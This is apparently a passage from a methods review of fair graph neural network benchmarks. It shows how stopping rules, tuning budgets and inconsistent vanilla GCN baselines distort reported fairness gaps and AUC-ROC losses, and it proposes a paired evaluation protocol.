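The model that goes to the test is one of several hundred, one for each epoch. Qian and colleagues trained NIFTY with GCN on German and applied three rules for choosing among them:

| Epoch kept | Accuracy | AUC-ROC | ΔSP | ΔEO | Clients approved (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps, given minimum accuracy and AUC-ROC | 69.2 | 62.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 238 |
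| Lowest validation loss | 69.2 | 64.8 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 216 |
| Highest validation AUC-ROC | 61.6 | 64.3 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 131 |

The last column is reconstructed from accuracy and F1, assuming that 175 of the 250 test clients were good risks. Under that assumption, the figures in every row correspond to whole numbers of people, so each row almost certainly comes from a single run.

Changing only the stopping rule moved ΔSP from 2.6 to 8.2 points and the number of approved clients from 131 to 238. A developer could therefore describe NIFTY on German as nearly fair or clearly unfair without changing the method. But the test set had only about 78 women, so changing the predictions for four or five of them would account for the difference between the smallest and largest gaps. A second run might have ranked the rules differently. On Bail and Credit, which have much larger test sets, NIFTY's ΔSP differed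 by only 0.7 and 1.2 points between the rules.

FairGNN was also sensitive. On NBA, its ΔSP ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and its ΔEO from 3.3 to 14.0. On Pokec-n, its ΔSP ranged from 0.7 to 3.2. Its AUC-ROC varied by at most 1.3 points on either graph.

The rule for choosing which training epoch to keep can affect older comparisons. Qian and colleagues point out that when Agarwal and colleagues introduced NIFTY, they kept the epoch with the lowest validation loss for NIFTY but the one with the highest validation AUC-ROC for FairGNN. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore have come from using different selection rules.

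Sasaki estimated how much the stopping rule matters across many more models. The estimate uses Shapley values, which divide the variation in a result among several factors by averaging what each factor explains when added in every possible order. The shares, in per cent, are:

| Graphs | Measure | Debiasing method | Architecture | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and Bail | AUC-ROC | 44 | 52 | 4 |
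| Credit and Bail | ΔSP | 55 | 7 | 38 |
| Credit and Bail | ΔEO | 12 | 39 | 49 |
| Pokec | AUC-ROC | 77 | 18 | 5 |
| Pokec | ΔSP | 84 | 1 | 15 |
| Pokec | ΔEO | 69 | 1 | 30 |
| Knowledge graphs | AUC-ROC | 70 | 13 | 17 |
| Knowledge graphs | ΔSP | 49 | 4 | 47 |
| Knowledge graphs | ΔEO | 48 | 2 | 50 |

If the labels for AUC-ROC and F1 are swapped in this table too, the stopping rule's shares for AUC-ROC are 1%, 4% and 10%. Either way, the rule affected the fairness gaps much more than it affected AUC-ROC. On Credit and Bail, it explained four times as much of the variation in ΔEO as the debiasing method did. These shares describe variation among Sasaki's models, so they would change with another set of methods or stopping rules. The analysis did not include the seed as a factor.

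Vanilla models were often more sensitive to the rule than debiased ones. On the Pokec graphs, the relative standard deviation of AUC-ROC and F1 across rules was 11% to 12% for vanilla models, compared with 2% to 3% for FairSIN. Because the AUC change is measured from the vanilla score, a poorly chosen rule can turn a loss into a gain by lowering that score, even if the debiased model's score barely changes.

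Tuning raises a similar problem. The search grids that Qian and colleagues list contain 54 combinations of settings for GCN, 72 for NIFTY and 288 for FairGNN. A larger grid gives a method more chances to find settings that suit the dataset, including ones unrelated to fairness, such as the learning rate. It also lets luck inflate the best validation score more. Suppose all settings were equally good, and their AUC-ROC on the German validation set differed only by independent errors of 1.7 points. The best of 54 would then look nearly four points better than it really was, and the best of 288 nearly five. A separate test set reveals this inflation, unless the settings were chosen by their test results.

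### The same vanilla GCN in different studies

A vanilla GCN on a standard dataset should be the most reproducible result in this field. Published AUC-ROC values nevertheless differ by more than most debiasing methods change them:

| Study | German | Bail | Credit | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, group fairness table | 67.4 | 84.6 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| Dong and colleagues, individual fairness table | 69.7 | 82.5 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
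| Agarwal and colleagues | – | 86.5 | – | – | – |
| *One Fits All* | – | 87.1 | – | – | – |
| Qian and colleagues | 73.8 | 88.8 | 67.6 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| *Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization* | – | 93.7 | – | – | – |
| Sasaki, large Pokec samples | – | 95.1 | 65.4 | 95.4 | 94.7 |
| Merchant and Castillo | about 69 | – | – | about 70 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 73.5 | – | – | – | – |
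| Ye and colleagues | – | – | 74.1 | – | – |
| Dai and Wang | – | – | – | 77.2 | – |

A dash means only that the value does not appear here. Sasaki's figures are again corrected for the swapped AUC-ROC and F1 labels.

Scores on Bail range from 82.5 to 95.1, and sampling error is only about half a point, so it explains almost none of the spread. Qian and colleagues report 88.8 and Sasaki reports 95.1, almost certainly on the same graph. Sasaki lists 642,616 edges, which is exactly Qian and colleagues' 311,870 counted in both directions plus one link from each of the 18,876 people to themselves. Sasaki trained on 60% of the people, whereas Qian and colleagues followed the splits of earlier fairness papers, some of which leave many people out. More training labels are a likely reason for Sasaki's higher score, since Klabunde and Lemmerich found that a GCN's errors fall steadily as labels are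 added.

Studies that use the Credit dataset don't always use the same graph. Sasaki's version has about 137,000 edges, a tenth of the 1.42 million in Qian and colleagues' version when both are counted the same way. Merchant and Castillo list other causes of differences between GNN studies, including training criteria, tuning and the software libraries a program links to.

The two tables from Dong and colleagues are the most troubling because they come from one benchmark with one stated procedure, yet the vanilla GCN's AUC-ROC differs between them by more than two points on German, Bail and Pokec-z. Chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain this. On Pokec-z the scores are 64.2 and 66.5, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5 over three runs. On AMiner-L they are 86.8 and 88.2, both with standard deviations of 0.1. Something other than the seed, perhaps the split or the settings,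 must have changed, and the printed standard deviations do not include its effect.

The benchmark's conclusions would change depending on which table's vanilla score is used. On Pokec-z, NIFTY loses 1.6 points against the first vanilla score and 3.9 against the second. On Bail, FairVGNN gains 0.1 points against the first and 2.3 against the second.

### A protocol for measuring the loss

A study that wants to measure how much AUC-ROC a debiasing method costs could proceed as follows:

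1. Draw at least ten splits and train with several seeds on each. For every split and seed, train the vanilla and the debiased model on the same people and test them on the same people.
2. Fix one stopping rule in advance and apply it to every model, using only validation data. Where the choice of rule is debatable, report the results under two or three.
3. Give the vanilla model the same tuning budget as the debiased one, and search ordinary settings such as the learning rate equally widely for both. Choose all settings before looking at the test results.
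4. Compute the AUC change and the change in each gap within each pair, then report their averages with confidence intervals. Record which group each gap favours, so that chance gaps in opposite directions remain visible.
5. Repeat this for several strengths of debiasing and plot the whole trade-off curve, with the share of people predicted positive at each point.
6. Run the procedure separately for GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN, and publish the individual predictions.

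Even an average over several runs can be imprecise. If the change in AUC has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the 95% confidence interval extends 5.0 points either side of the average with three runs, 2.5 with five and 0.9 with twenty. Qian, Pham and colleagues recommend comparing two sets of runs with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses the ranks of their results. With three runs of each model, that test can't reach the usual 5% threshold even if every debiased run scores below every vanilla run.

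These intervals describe variation in training on one split. Calculating an interval across splits is harder because random splits of one dataset share many people. Treating ten splits as ten independent experiments makes the interval too narrow. Resampling people as well as runs gives a more realistic interval.

More training runs cannot make up for the small size of the German dataset. Five-fold cross-validation would test each of its 1,000 clients once, but the standard errors would still be about 1.7 points for AUC-ROC and 2.7 for ΔSP. Pairing could reduce the standard error of the change in AUC-ROC to about one point. That would be enough to detect a five-point loss, but not to distinguish a one-point loss from no loss.

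Dong and colleagues plotted AUC-ROC against ΔEO for the FairGNN models from their search on Credit and drew the Pareto frontier through the best of them. Plots like this make it possible to compare how much AUC-ROC methods lose at the same fairness gap, such as a ΔSP of 5 points. But a frontier drawn through single runs includes some that did well by chance. To produce a more reliable curve, researchers would choose settings on validation data, average many runs at each setting, and show intervals for both AUC-ROC and the fairness gap at every point.
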